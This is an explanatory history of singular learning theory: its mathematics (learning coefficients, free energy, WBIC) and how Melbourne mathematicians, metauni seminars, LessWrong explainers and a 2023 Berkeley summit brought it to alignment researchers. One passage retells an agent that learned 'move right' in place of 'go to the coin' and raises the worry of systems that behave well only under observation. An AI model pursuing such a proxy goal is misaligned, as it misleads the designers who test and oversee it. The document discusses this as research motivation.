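# How singular learning theory brought academic mathematicians and AI alignment researchers together

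## What is singular learning theory, and why did alignment researchers want it?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give exactly the same predictions. Its main tool is algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, founded the theory and worked on it with his students and collaborators for about twenty years, mostly before a small academic audience. Between about 2020 and 2023, a group of mathematicians in Melbourne took it up, and through them it reached researchers in AI alignment, who try to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. Some of these researchers then founded Timaeus, a nonprofit based on the theory, and announced it in October 2023.

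Alignment researchers hoped to explain which solution a network reaches when many fit the training data equally well. Watanabe had proved a theorem on nearly this question, though for an idealised kind of learning.

### Models, loss and the posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w. In a neural network, w is the list of all the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and its length d can be in the billions. The data come from an unknown distribution q(x), which statisticians call the truth. The loss Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over n data points, and it is low when the model with parameter w gives those points high probability. For a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise around it, the loss is mean squared error up to constants.

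As the amount of data grows, the loss converges to a fixed function L(w). If w₀ is a parameter with the lowest possible loss, the excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) measures how much worse the parameter w is than w₀. K is never negative, and it is zero exactly when w also has the lowest possible loss.

Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They start from random weights, compute the loss on a small batch of examples, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat, often millions of times. The result is a single setting of all the weights.

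Bayesian learning instead produces a distribution over all parameters. The statistician chooses a prior φ(w), which expresses how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by exp(−nLₙ(w)), the probability of the data under that parameter. Rescaling this product so that it totals one gives the Bayesian posterior. Watanabe's theorems are about this posterior, which concentrates where the loss is low as n grows.

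### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics describes the piling-up very well for models called regular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as regular if it is identifiable, meaning that no two parameters produce the same distribution, and its Fisher information matrix is positive-definite. That matrix measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the parameter moves slightly in each direction. It is degenerate, and so not positive-definite, if the distribution doesn't change to first order in some direction. A model that fails either condition is singular.

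Ordinary linear regression is a regular model. Its loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, and given enough data the posterior is approximately Gaussian around that point.

A network with one hidden neuron that computes a·ReLU(bx) already breaks both conditions. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6x for positive x and zero otherwise. The output is the same with a = 1 and b = 6, or with a = 12 and b = ½. The parameters that compute this function form a curve. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, used this rescaling in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, as the quick way to see that a ReLU network is singular, but he also called it boring. The same rescaling is possible almost everywhere in the space of weights, and if it were the only complication,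 one could factor it out and continue using the classical theory.

Suppose, however, that the truth is the zero function. Then the solution is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. Elsewhere on the lines, only one weight can vary without spoiling the solution. At the origin either weight can vary, but not both at once, and no smooth curve looks like that near a point. Geometers call such a point a singularity. The kind of freedom, or degeneracy, differs from place to place, and Murfet sees SLT as centrally about how these kinds trade off against one another and against accuracy.

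Singular models are common. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) counts neural networks, mixture models, matrix factorisations, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models among them, which covers almost everything statisticians build to extract hidden structure from data.

### The free energy formula

The central result concerns the free energy. Take a region of parameters, add up φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)) over it, and take the negative logarithm. A region with low free energy holds a large share of the posterior, and because the scale is logarithmic, a difference of 2.3 in free energy is a factor of ten in posterior weight. Watanabe proved that for large n

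Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

The term nLₙ(w₀) is the loss of the best parameter, summed over the data. The number λ is the learning coefficient, which geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is usually of minor importance.

Both λ and m describe how fast the prior-weighted volume of parameters with K(w) below ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. For the models the theory covers, this volume behaves like ε^λ times log(1/ε) to the power m − 1. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so nearly perfect parameters are plentiful.

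A short sketch shows how this volume leads to the term λ log n. The data multiply the weight of w, relative to that of the best parameter, by roughly exp(−nK(w)). This factor is close to one while K is below 1/n and falls off quickly beyond that, so the parameters that keep their weight after n data points are roughly those with K below 1/n. They occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n. The proof is much harder than this sketch, mostly because of the random noise in Lₙ near the singularities.

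For a regular model, the same argument gives the classical answer. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, the posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2) around w₀. In d dimensions, that ball has volume of order n^(−d/2), so the penalty is (d/2) log n. Adding this penalty to the summed loss gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have long used to compare models. SLT contains the BIC as the case λ = d/2. In singular models, λ is less than d/2, often much less, provided the prior is positive at the singularities.

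The difference is large for networks. At n = 10,000, the BIC's complexity penalty for a network with a million parameters would be about 4.6 million, so large that hardly anyone could justify choosing such a network. Murfet and colleagues call this reasoning a serious mathematical error, since the derivation of the BIC holds only for regular models. Counting parameters had also failed in practice. Levine recalls the finding that large networks can reach zero training error on random labels, and that a two-layer network needs only two parameters per data point, plus one per input dimension, to fit any labelling. Bounds based on the number of parameters cannot explain why the same networks do well on new data when the labels are real.

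### A worked example

The smallest case has one parameter. Suppose a model has two perfect solutions, far apart, and call w the distance from whichever solution one is looking at. Near one of them the excess loss is K = w². Near the other it is K = w⁴, which is much flatter at the bottom. (A model that predicts wx when the truth is zero has an excess loss of the quadratic kind; one that predicts w²x has the quartic kind.)

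For the quadratic solution, K is below ε when w is within √ε of zero, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For the quartic solution, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With n = 10,000, the relevant ε is 0.0001, and log n is about 9.2.

| | K = w² | K = w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Length of the interval where K is below 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Penalty λ log n at n = 10,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
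| Integral of exp(−nK) at n = 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.181 |

The penalties differ by 2.3, so the quartic solution gets about ten times the posterior weight. Direct integration, in the last row, confirms the ratio. The Bayesian posterior favours the quartic solution even though both solutions fit the truth perfectly. The ratio grows as the fourth root of n, from about 3 at a hundred data points to 10 at ten thousand and 32 at a million.

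This comparison ignores constants, which can matter at any finite n. If the quadratic solution were a hundred times shallower, with K = 0.01w², the two solutions would come out about even at n = 10,000. But changing the steepness shifts the free energy by a fixed amount, while the effect of a difference in λ grows with log n. Murfet and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of measuring a solution's "flatness" by its curvature, since curvature contributes to the constant.

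Counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards also fails to give λ. The function w⁴ has no curvature at w = 0, so this count would give the model zero effective parameters, even though moving w changes its predictions. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, uses examples like this to argue that 2λ is the proper measure of effective dimension. For the quartic solution, 2λ is one half. Where the excess loss is a sum of squares, 2λ matches the intuitive count of the parameters that matter. In Murfet's example, the model has ten parameters but the sum contains only eight squares, so λ is 4 and two parameters have no effect on the loss.

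The one-neuron network falls between these cases. When the true function is zero, the network's excess loss is proportional to a²b². Within a square around the origin, the region where this loss is below ε lies along the two axes, and Levine gives its area as of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). So λ is 1/2 and m is 2. For n = 10,000, the BIC penalty would be 9.2, since there are two weights. The singular formula gives 4.6 minus 2.2 from the log log n term, or about 2.4.

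In real networks K is much more complicated, and algebraic geometry provides a way to simplify it. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that, after a suitable change of coordinates, any K of the right kind becomes a product of even powers of the coordinates in each local patch. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) then calculates λ from the exponents as the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k). Here 2k is the power of a coordinate in K, and h is its power in the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume. For w² and w⁴ no change is needed, so h is zero and the formula gives 1/2 and 1/4. Finding the coordinates for a large network by hand is infeasible, and researchers later turned to estimating λ by sampling.

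The formula also applies to each region separately. Each region has its own lowest loss and its own λ, and the posterior concentrates on the region where n times the loss plus λ log n is smallest. It can therefore favor a less accurate but more degenerate solution when n is small enough. At n = 10,000, the quartic solution in the example above could have a loss up to about 0.0002 higher per data point and still be favored. Since n grows faster than log n, the posterior eventually favors the more accurate solution, and it may then jump from one region to another, which Watanabe calls a phase transition.

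When the model can represent the truth exactly and predictions are averaged over the whole posterior, the same coefficient determines the expected error on new data, which is λ/n to leading order. So among equally accurate solutions, the posterior concentrates on those for which this error is smallest. In the general case, however, Watanabe notes that the region with the lowest free energy does not always have the lowest prediction error.

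### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the excess loss to be an analytic function, roughly one that equals its power series. The prior must also not be zero at the singularities. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice, is zero there, which makes λ at least d/2 and removes the advantage. The simplest versions of the theorem also require some parameter to reproduce the true distribution exactly. For cases where none does, Watanabe has a weaker condition, which requires the random variation of the loss to stay in proportion to its average. If that condition also fails, the free energy behaves differently.

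For anyone applying the result, a more important condition is that the model stays fixed while n goes to infinity. Watanabe remarks that even a huge data set is far from infinite for a deep network, and Murfet said in the interview that the terms the formula leaves out could, in principle, make its predictions wrong at realistic sizes. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

The theorem is also about a posterior, which nobody computes for a large network. Engineers run SGD and keep one parameter. This matters even within the theory, because the λ/n law applies to the average over the posterior. For the single best-fitting parameter, Murfet and colleagues report a different, generally larger constant in place of λ. There are reasons to think that SGD and Bayesian learning are related, and Levine cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update.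 But that derivation does not by itself show that SGD favours solutions with small λ, and Levine still lists the question as open in September 2026.

### What alignment researchers were looking for in 2022

In 2022, AI alignment was a young field whose researchers worked in AI companies, in universities and outside both. Much of their discussion took place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they posted long essays and argued in the comments, usually without peer review. Posts often opened with a note on how far to trust them. Carroll's *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), an introduction for these readers, includes such a note, which says that Watanabe had rigorously proven the core theorems but that their implications for modern deep learning and alignment were "still speculative".

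Philanthropy paid for a good part of the work, and people without a university post could get funding. Carroll, who had finished a master's degree in mathematics under Murfet in 2021, wrote his introduction with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, he also worked as an independent researcher with money from Lightspeed Grants. Senior researchers were scarcer than funding for beginners. Mentoring programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for a first project, grew in response to that shortage. The field therefore had good reason to welcome mathematics professors and an existing body of theorems.

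It also had a problem that suited them, which was that engineers choose a network's data, loss and architecture but not the procedure the network learns for getting a low loss, and they usually cannot read that procedure off the weights afterwards. Levine retells a standard example, in which researchers trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it kept moving right when the researchers moved the coin. As long as the coin stayed in its usual place, "move right" and "go to the coin" scored equally well, so no test on levels of the same kind could have distinguished them. Alignment researchers worry about the same problem at a larger scale, where a system behaves well under observation because it has learned something that merely coincides with what its designers wanted.

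Lin (2023) wrote in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that it would help to understand the structure of the knowledge inside an AI system and the process that builds it. He thought serious progress on alignment would probably need a breakthrough in this understanding, though he did not expect it to solve alignment.

SLT addressed this wish quite directly by treating the existence of many equally good solutions as the normal case, assigning each a number, and giving a rule for which of them Bayesian learning will favour. Watanabe later drew his own connection to alignment. In an identifiable model, each parameter has a definite role, so one can inspect the parameters to see why the model gave a certain answer. The roles are not fixed in a singular model, so inspecting the weights does not settle whether it has learned what its designer intended.

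The formula predicts which solution wins, but it doesn't guarantee that the right one does because, as Levine points out, nothing in it refers to the designer's intentions. If "move right" had a smaller learning coefficient than "go to the coin", the posterior would settle on "move right", and more data of the same kind would only make it concentrate there more. Knowing this in advance would be very useful to a safety researcher, provided someone could work out the two coefficients and SGD behaved enough like the Bayesian ideal.

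## Who studied the theory before 2022, and how did Melbourne take it up?

When Murfet began reading about SLT, its community consisted of Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, most of them in Japan. Murfet named one exception to AXRP, Shaowei Lin, who had written a doctoral thesis on SLT in the United States with Bernd Sturmfels, a mathematician at Berkeley. Watanabe had published two textbooks, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* in 2009 and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* in 2018, and newcomers still start with them. In *singular learning theory 2026*, the page for his lecture course at KU Leuven in Belgium, Windisch (2026) calls the earlier book "the standard reference", lists the later one as a supplement, and recommends Lin's 2011 thesis.

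Mathematicians had studied the number λ since the 1960s as a property of integrals near singularities, and Watanabe found that it also governs Bayesian learning. He developed the free energy formula over about a decade. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) recounts that he first proved it for the average over data sets, when some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly. By 2009 he had a version for individual data sets, and in 2010 he extended it to some cases where no parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly.

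The formula doesn't give the value of λ for any particular model, and much of the field's work was finding it. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe did this in 2005 for reduced rank regression, a form of matrix factorisation that writes a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Many different pairs have the same product, and the excess loss a²b² from the one-neuron network above is the smallest case of this kind. Keisuke Yamazaki and Watanabe studied mixtures of normal distributions and Boltzmann machines. Outside Japan, Dmitry Rusakov and Dan Geiger, and later Piotr Zwiernik, worked on graphical models, in which a graph records which variables depend on which. According to Murfet, there were dozens of papers on models other than neural networks.

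### A criterion that statisticians could use

These results had a practical drawback, because λ depends on the true distribution, which a statistician with real data does not know. Watanabe addressed this with the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which he circulated in 2012 and published in a journal in 2013.

WBIC is the average of the summed loss nLₙ(w) over a flattened version of the posterior. The posterior weights each parameter w by φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)), while the flattened version uses φ(w)·exp(−nβLₙ(w)), with β smaller than one. For WBIC, β = 1/log n. Physicists call β an inverse temperature, and a small β corresponds to a high temperature, at which the distribution spreads out over worse parameters.

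This choice of β works because the average summed loss at inverse temperature β exceeds nLₙ(w₀) by about λ/β. With β = 1/log n, the excess is λ log n, so the average reproduces the two main terms of the free energy even when λ is unknown. In the worked example above, n = 10,000 gives β of about 0.11, and the average of nK over the flattened distribution is 4.6 for K = w² and 2.3 for K = w⁴, matching the penalties in the table. Researchers could also estimate λ from data by repeating the calculation at several temperatures and taking the slope of the average loss against temperature, 1/β.

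WBIC takes little computation by the standards of Bayesian model comparison. A common alternative, thermodynamic integration, requires samples at a series of temperatures between the prior and the posterior. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) explains why one temperature can suffice. By the mean value theorem, there is always a single temperature at which the average loss equals the free energy. Watanabe proved that the corresponding inverse temperature, β, approaches 1/log n as the sample size n grows.

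At realistic sample sizes, however, 1/log n can differ appreciably from the right value. Friel and colleagues tested WBIC on four models, from a simple normal distribution to a Gaussian mixture, which is singular. It performed adequately with informative priors but tended to overstate how well the data supported the models, particularly in small samples. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, traced the bias to a term of constant size and reduced it with a correction.

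Statisticians were using and repairing WBIC, a piece of SLT, before any alignment researcher took an interest. How widely they used it is less clear. In 2024, Murfet described it as "very widely used" where people use the BIC. Friel and colleagues, writing only a few years after Watanabe introduced it, said it had received "little practical consideration". Beyond Watanabe's own work, they could point to one application in reduced rank regression and another in Gaussian process regression.

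### Why deep learning researchers had missed it

Neural networks were one of Watanabe's original reasons for developing the theory. He was writing about them when tanh was the usual activation function, well before ReLU became standard, and in 2007 he published *Almost All Learning Machines are Singular*. But in 2020 Murfet and colleagues wrote that the theory had made "little inroads" into the study of deep learning.

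The difficulty of learning the theory was probably part of the reason. A reader needs Bayesian statistics, empirical processes (the study of how averages over random data fluctuate) and resolution of singularities, and few people learn all three. Researchers working on modern networks also could not be sure the theory would help them. Mathematicians had worked out λ exactly for some small networks, with considerable effort, but nobody had a method for large ones. WBIC did not help much, since it requires samples from a posterior, and the standard sampling methods do not scale to large networks. Deep learning theorists, meanwhile, were trying to bound a network's error on new data using the size of its weights or the behaviour of SGD, and most of them did not need a posterior.

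A few outsiders looked at the theory. In September 2019, Mehdi Garrousian led a session on Watanabe's results for a machine-learning discussion group. One listing of AISC's recording of the session, *A Survey of Singular Learning*, showed 598 views.

### Murfet's route

Murfet came from pure mathematics, where he had spent many years on derived categories, an abstract part of algebraic geometry, and on the mathematics of string theory. He then worked on linear logic, which tracks each use of an assumption in a proof. Friends and colleagues from his postdoc at UCLA had told him about deep learning when it took off between 2012 and 2014. He was a programmer and found it interesting, but only as engineering.

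Two results made Murfet reconsider. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2017, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, reported that a network's error falls along a regular curve, a power law, as its training data grow. Murfet told AXRP that after these results he suspected deep learning had "some deep scientific content". He wanted to understand what holds for large learning machines in general, regardless of how engineers build them.

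He looked for a way to approach this with the mathematics he already knew, and opened Watanabe's 2009 book. He didn't believe its claim that geometry was useful for statistics. He took it for "some kind of crazy theory" and put the book away, though he eventually came back to it. Even an algebraic geometer already looking for a mathematical account of deep learning dismissed the book at first, so it is not surprising that most machine-learning researchers never opened it.

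### The 2020 paper

In October 2020, Murfet and five colleagues at the University of Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics released *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. They wrote it as an invitation to other researchers. Much of it restates Watanabe's results, including the objections to the BIC and to curvature described earlier, for readers who knew neural networks. The rest reports two sets of small experiments.

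One set of experiments tested the claim that averaging over the posterior gives a smaller error on new data than a single fitted parameter does. Murfet and colleagues trained small networks with three inputs and three outputs, froze the early layers, and sampled only the last one or two layers, which together had 18 weights. They estimated each method's constant, the number that takes the place of λ in the λ/n law, from how fast the error fell as n grew. A smaller constant means a smaller error for the same n.

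| Method | 1 frozen hidden layer, linear end | 5 frozen hidden layers, linear end | 1 frozen hidden layer, ReLU end | 5 frozen hidden layers, ReLU end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the last two layers | 9.71 | 1.29 | 3.12 | 0.84 |
| Sampling the last layer only | 6.41 | 1.30 | 3.15 | 1.47 |
| Single most probable parameter | 10.71 | 1.44 | 5.34 | 1.98 |
| Gaussian approximation, last layer only | 2,155 | 2,039 | 1,121 | 1,416 |

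Sampling beat the single parameter in all four networks. Sampling both layers lowered the constant by only about a tenth with a linear end, but by roughly half with a ReLU end. The Gaussian approximation (Laplace's method, the classical choice here) did far worse than either sampling or the single parameter, and its constant for both layers together was infinite. Murfet and colleagues had predicted trouble there, because the last two layers form a singular model. But they had expected the approximation to be sound for the last layer alone, so singularity does not obviously explain the large numbers in the bottom row.

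The other set tested whether λ rises as the truth becomes more complicated relative to the model, which cannot happen in a regular model. The team used a ReLU network with five hidden neurons and 21 weights, and generated data from target functions built from three, four or five neurons. They estimated λ from 1,000 data points in each case, using Watanabe's temperature method.

The estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. They rise as predicted, but the steps are smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.025 for the first two estimates. Because the loss of a ReLU network need not be analytic, the team repeated the test with a smooth activation function very close to ReLU and got nearly the same values.

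The size of the estimates is hard to interpret. A regular model with 21 weights would have λ = 10.5. For the five-neuron target, Murfet and colleagues calculated that λ would be 8 if the excess loss were a plain sum of squares near the perfect solutions. They measured 0.56 and concluded that the loss has a quite different shape there. They may be right, but a sampler that explores too little of the posterior would also give a value that is too low, and they suspected that their sampler had struggled with the singular layers in the prediction experiment. The paper is better evidence that researchers could ask Watanabe's questions about ReLU networks than it is for any particular value of λ.

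The paper ended with a list of open problems, including how to estimate λ in modern networks and how SGD relates to the posterior. Another concerned real data, which no setting of the weights reproduces exactly. Murfet and colleagues thought the power laws Hestness had found might be a sign of new phenomena in that case.

### The group in Melbourne

Susan Wei, a statistician and the paper's second author, hosted the code for these experiments. A small group of students around her and Murfet began studying different parts of the theory.

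Liam Carroll's master's thesis of October 2021, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, came closest to what alignment researchers later wanted. According to his summary in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, he sampled the posterior of simple two-layer ReLU networks while gradually changing the true distribution, and found first- and second-order phase transitions. A transition is first-order if the slope of the free energy jumps, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps. Because Carroll varied the true distribution rather than the number of data points, and studied the posterior rather than a network in training, his thesis showed that such transitions occur in small networks, but not that they occur during training with SGD.

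Edmund Lau's doctoral work extended the minimum description length principle to singular models, according to the University of Sydney's programme for a 2025 series on the mathematics of AI safety. Under that principle, the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Watanabe had listed the principle in 2012 among the methods that fail when a model is singular.

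Will Troiani's interests were closer to Murfet's earlier ones. He helped run seminars on the foundations of mathematics and on category theory and computation, and he and Murfet later wrote *Programs as Singularities*, which Timaeus announced in April 2025. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, another master's student, presented his thesis to the group's SLT seminar. Murfet says that, of the people around him, Farrugia-Roberts cared most about alignment.

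### metauni

The group held that seminar in metauni, a set of virtual rooms inside Roblox, an online platform for building and sharing 3D games. According to metauni's own chronology, it was founded on 11 January 2021 and held its first public event on 22 January. Murfet is first on metauni's list of software contributors, and volunteers built much of the rest.

Participants entered as game characters, walked up to a shared whiteboard and listened to a speaker who wrote on it. James Clift had working boards by 1 February 2021, and a replay feature was available by May. From December, a seminar's writing could stay on the boards after the session ended. Voice chat that depended on a character's position followed in January 2022. The organisers arranged events through the chat service Discord and put recordings on YouTube. They also gave away their software and offered to teach others how to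 run and record seminars.

The home page read "All are welcome," and visitors needed a Roblox account but no university affiliation. The programme ranged from Euclid to cryptography and included a reading group on technical and philosophical topics in AI safety, which Farrugia-Roberts ran separately from Murfet's SLT seminar. Someone who came for the algebraic geometry could find a discussion of alignment in the same place, and vice versa.

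The SLT seminar started about a year after metauni itself. Windisch dates it to 2022–2023. The list of its recordings includes a twentieth session on the state of scaling laws in "late 2022", so if sessions were roughly weekly, the seminar began well before the end of that year. The early sessions covered Watanabe's theory in order, from "What is learning?" through the asymptotics of the free energy to the main theorems in sessions 12 and 13. Later sessions covered the geometry of tanh networks and in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Session 37 was the first part of "SLT and alignment".

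There is some evidence that outsiders learned from these sessions. Windisch recommends the recordings to his students in Leuven and notes that the seminar's page has many useful links. GreaterWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* page, which gathers LessWrong posts on the subject, takes its reading list from the metauni seminar and acknowledges the source. Individual recordings had small audiences, however. Copies of the video listings show 102 plays for the twelfth session of *singular learning theory* and 135 for the twenty-first. These counts leave out anyone who attended live, and a session on the proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry is unlikely to attract a large audience anywhere.

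Not everyone who mattered later came to SLT through the seminar. Months before it began, Gietelink Oldenziel (2021) presented statistical models and the Fisher information matrix in *Singular Information Geometry*, a set of slides dated 12 May. He later wrote to Murfet to ask what the theory could do for alignment.

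## How did it reach alignment researchers in 2022 and 2023?

Contact began with Gietelink Oldenziel's emails to Murfet. Forum posts and a series of meetings in 2023 then brought in more people, and in October a few of them announced Timaeus. The posts and meeting announcements are public. The account here of the emails, which are not public, is the one Murfet gave later.

### The emails and Murfet's first answer

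Murfet told AXRP in May 2024 that he had been reading Watanabe's book in Melbourne with a few students when Gietelink Oldenziel found him. He said he ignored the first email because he doesn't get to every message people send him. Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, and asked how SLT might apply to alignment, if at all. Murfet answered that he did not think it was useful.

He had two reasons for this. The alignment writing he could follow immediately was by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, who prove theorems about idealised reasoning agents, and it seemed far from statistical learning theory. Singular learning theory also seemed far from practice, because nobody knew whether stochastic gradient descent was similar enough to Bayesian learning for Watanabe's results to apply.

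Murfet gave AXRP two main reasons for changing his mind. One was that his beliefs were inconsistent. He had read a good deal of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote about the difficulty of controlling machines decades before the alignment field existed. Murfet thought the problem was serious but not pressing, because AI did not work. He later came to believe that AI would work, but did not connect the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel asked his question.

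The other reason was that AI might weaken his motive for doing mathematics. He wanted to contribute something to a collective effort that another person might not find for decades, and he had much less reason to do so if a machine would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents. He had already begun to move from pure mathematics towards learning machines, so alignment was not a large further step. He also credited many conversations, above all those with Farrugia-Roberts.

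As Murfet read more about alignment, he got a clearer idea of where SLT might apply. On the AXRP podcast, he cited a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that the abilities of AI systems will carry over to new situations better than their alignment does. In Murfet's version, engineers align a model largely by choosing its training data. Some patterns in the data, such as arithmetic, explain a vast range of examples, and a network may build them in deeply. The behaviour that engineers add through further training may be shallower, and so break first when the data change. Murfet thinks that telling deep structure from shallow is a geometric question that an extended SLT could help answer. He called this a motivating story that did not yet have much support.

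All of this is recollection, but Murfet had described some of it earlier, in an interview with Gietelink Oldenziel for LessWrong. In the edited version, which appeared in early 2023, he credited Farrugia-Roberts with prompting him to read the alignment literature and described a research career that a machine could match for 30 cents of electricity. He also named two influences that he left out of his explanation to AXRP: a 2020 essay on scaling by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, and the ability of the language model GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt.

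Murfet was less definite about the usefulness of SLT in the interview than the later story suggests. When Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether deep mathematics could help with alignment, Murfet replied that he didn't know and that it was not yet obvious to him. He also doubted whether alignment was possible at all. He was publicly undecided in early 2023, so the flat "no" must belong to an earlier private exchange. He gave AXRP no date for the emails, but they probably go back to 2022 or before, since the two men knew each other's views well by the time of the interview. Murfet's dates need some care, because in the interview he placed Hestness's 2017 scaling paper in September 2019.

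### Explainers on LessWrong

Jesse Hoogland, who had a master's degree in theoretical physics, wrote the first widely read introduction to the theory for alignment researchers. He did so under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger in the winter 2022 round of MATS, the mentoring programme, and posted it on LessWrong shortly before the interview appeared. Daniel Filan, who presents AXRP, remembers meeting Hoogland at an Effective Altruism Global conference, where Hoogland said he was interested in "this weird math theory" and Filan encouraged him to pursue it.

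The Melbourne group's teaching had reached Hoogland, who relied on Carroll's thesis and the metauni seminars and notes as well as Watanabe's 2009 book. Murfet, Lau and Gietelink Oldenziel commented on his draft. He presented SLT as an explanation of why networks with more weights than they seem to need still do well on new data. He used the language of physics, treating the loss as an energy and the posterior as a system at equilibrium. He also listed objections, and said his biggest doubt came from the unclear relation between Bayesian inference and SGD.

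A reader of Watanabe's books meets a much harder text. The central step there, from the geometry of K to the free energy, goes through the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

This integral is finite for positive z and first becomes infinite as z falls to −λ. If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, the integral is 1/(2z + 1) for K = w² and 1/(4z + 1) for K = w⁴. These become infinite at z = −1/2 and z = −1/4, so the learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, as in the volume calculation. For the one-neuron network, with K = a²b², the integral is 1/(2z + 1)². Here λ is again 1/2, and the square in the denominator gives the multiplicity, m = 2.

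The zeta function is useful because it contains the same information as the posterior. Suppose the parameters with K below t have volume t^λ, for t between 0 and 1. Their density at level t is then λt^(λ−1). Multiplying this density by t^z and integrating gives λ/(z + λ), which is infinite at z = −λ. Bayesian learning multiplies the density by exp(−nt) before integrating, which gives a constant times n^(−λ) for large n. The negative logarithm of this result contains the λ log n penalty.

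Hoogland left out the zeta function, explained resolution of singularities with a picture, described λ as a measure of how bad a singularity is, and stated the free energy formula without proof. Unlike the 2009 book, the post was short and simple enough for anyone with some calculus and probability to read in an evening.

The shorter route left gaps, and readers found some of them in the comments. One reader imagined fitting polynomials to three data points, where exactly one quadratic passes through all three but a family of quartics does too. If a family of perfect solutions means fewer effective parameters, the quartic model should be no more complex than the quadratic, yet people expect it to do worse on new data. The puzzle goes away in Watanabe's setting because K measures the loss over the whole distribution, not over three points. With enough varied data, only one quartic fits, so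 λ is half the number of coefficients, which is 5/2 for the quartic model and 3/2 for the quadratic. No one in the comments quite reached this answer.

Carroll's series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* is written at a level between the two. It defines the main terms and works through small examples, but leaves the proofs to Watanabe. Carroll says the series puts his master's thesis into "a more palatable format", and that he timed the posts to coincide with the summit in Berkeley. He had planned a final post on alignment, but in a later note he instead referred readers to the post that introduced developmental interpretability, the proposal to study how structure forms in a network during training. He also added references to the summit's lectures.

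The series remained a useful starting point. The organisers of the Oxford conference recommended it to participants that autumn, and *SLT for AI Safety* (2025) still refers readers to it for the technical fundamentals. But even with the series, the subject was not easy. In *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, Järviniemi (2024) invents a character who hears a lot of people talking about SLT. She thinks she might start to understand it after a dozen hours of lectures, but she doesn't expect to watch them.

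### The Berkeley summit

In April 2023 the organisers announced a two-week meeting in Berkeley on SLT and alignment. They wanted to introduce alignment researchers to the theory, start collaborations and develop tools. The announcement described SLT as a way to detect phase transitions during training. Murfet told AXRP that he had preliminary ideas of this kind in mid-2023, so some version of them was public slightly earlier than he remembered.

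The first week, called the Primer, was online and open to anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. Its planned lectures covered thermodynamics, catastrophe theory (the study of how smooth changes in a system cause sudden jumps), algebraic geometry and SLT. Other sessions covered experiments and introduced alignment and mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out the procedures inside a trained network). The organisers thus assumed that the mathematicians and the alignment researchers did not know each other's subjects.

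The second week was for research, mainly on the geometry behind toy models of superposition, which are small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had studied these networks in 2022. The networks were simple enough to analyze with the theory and already familiar to alignment researchers. The plan also included a weekend hackathon to build new tools from SLT.

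The call and Lin's notice of 17 June differ in some details.

| | Call, after an edit | Lin's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 19 June to 2 July | 19 June to 1 July |
| First week | Online, 19–23 June | Tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute |
| Second week | In person from 24 June, at the Rose Garden Inn | Rose Garden Inn in the abstract, "Atlantis" at 2401 Piedmont Avenue in the main text |

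The dates differ by one day, a Sunday. The venue is harder to settle because Lin's notice names both places. The call mentions limited accommodation, so participants may have slept at the inn and met at Atlantis, but neither announcement describes this arrangement.

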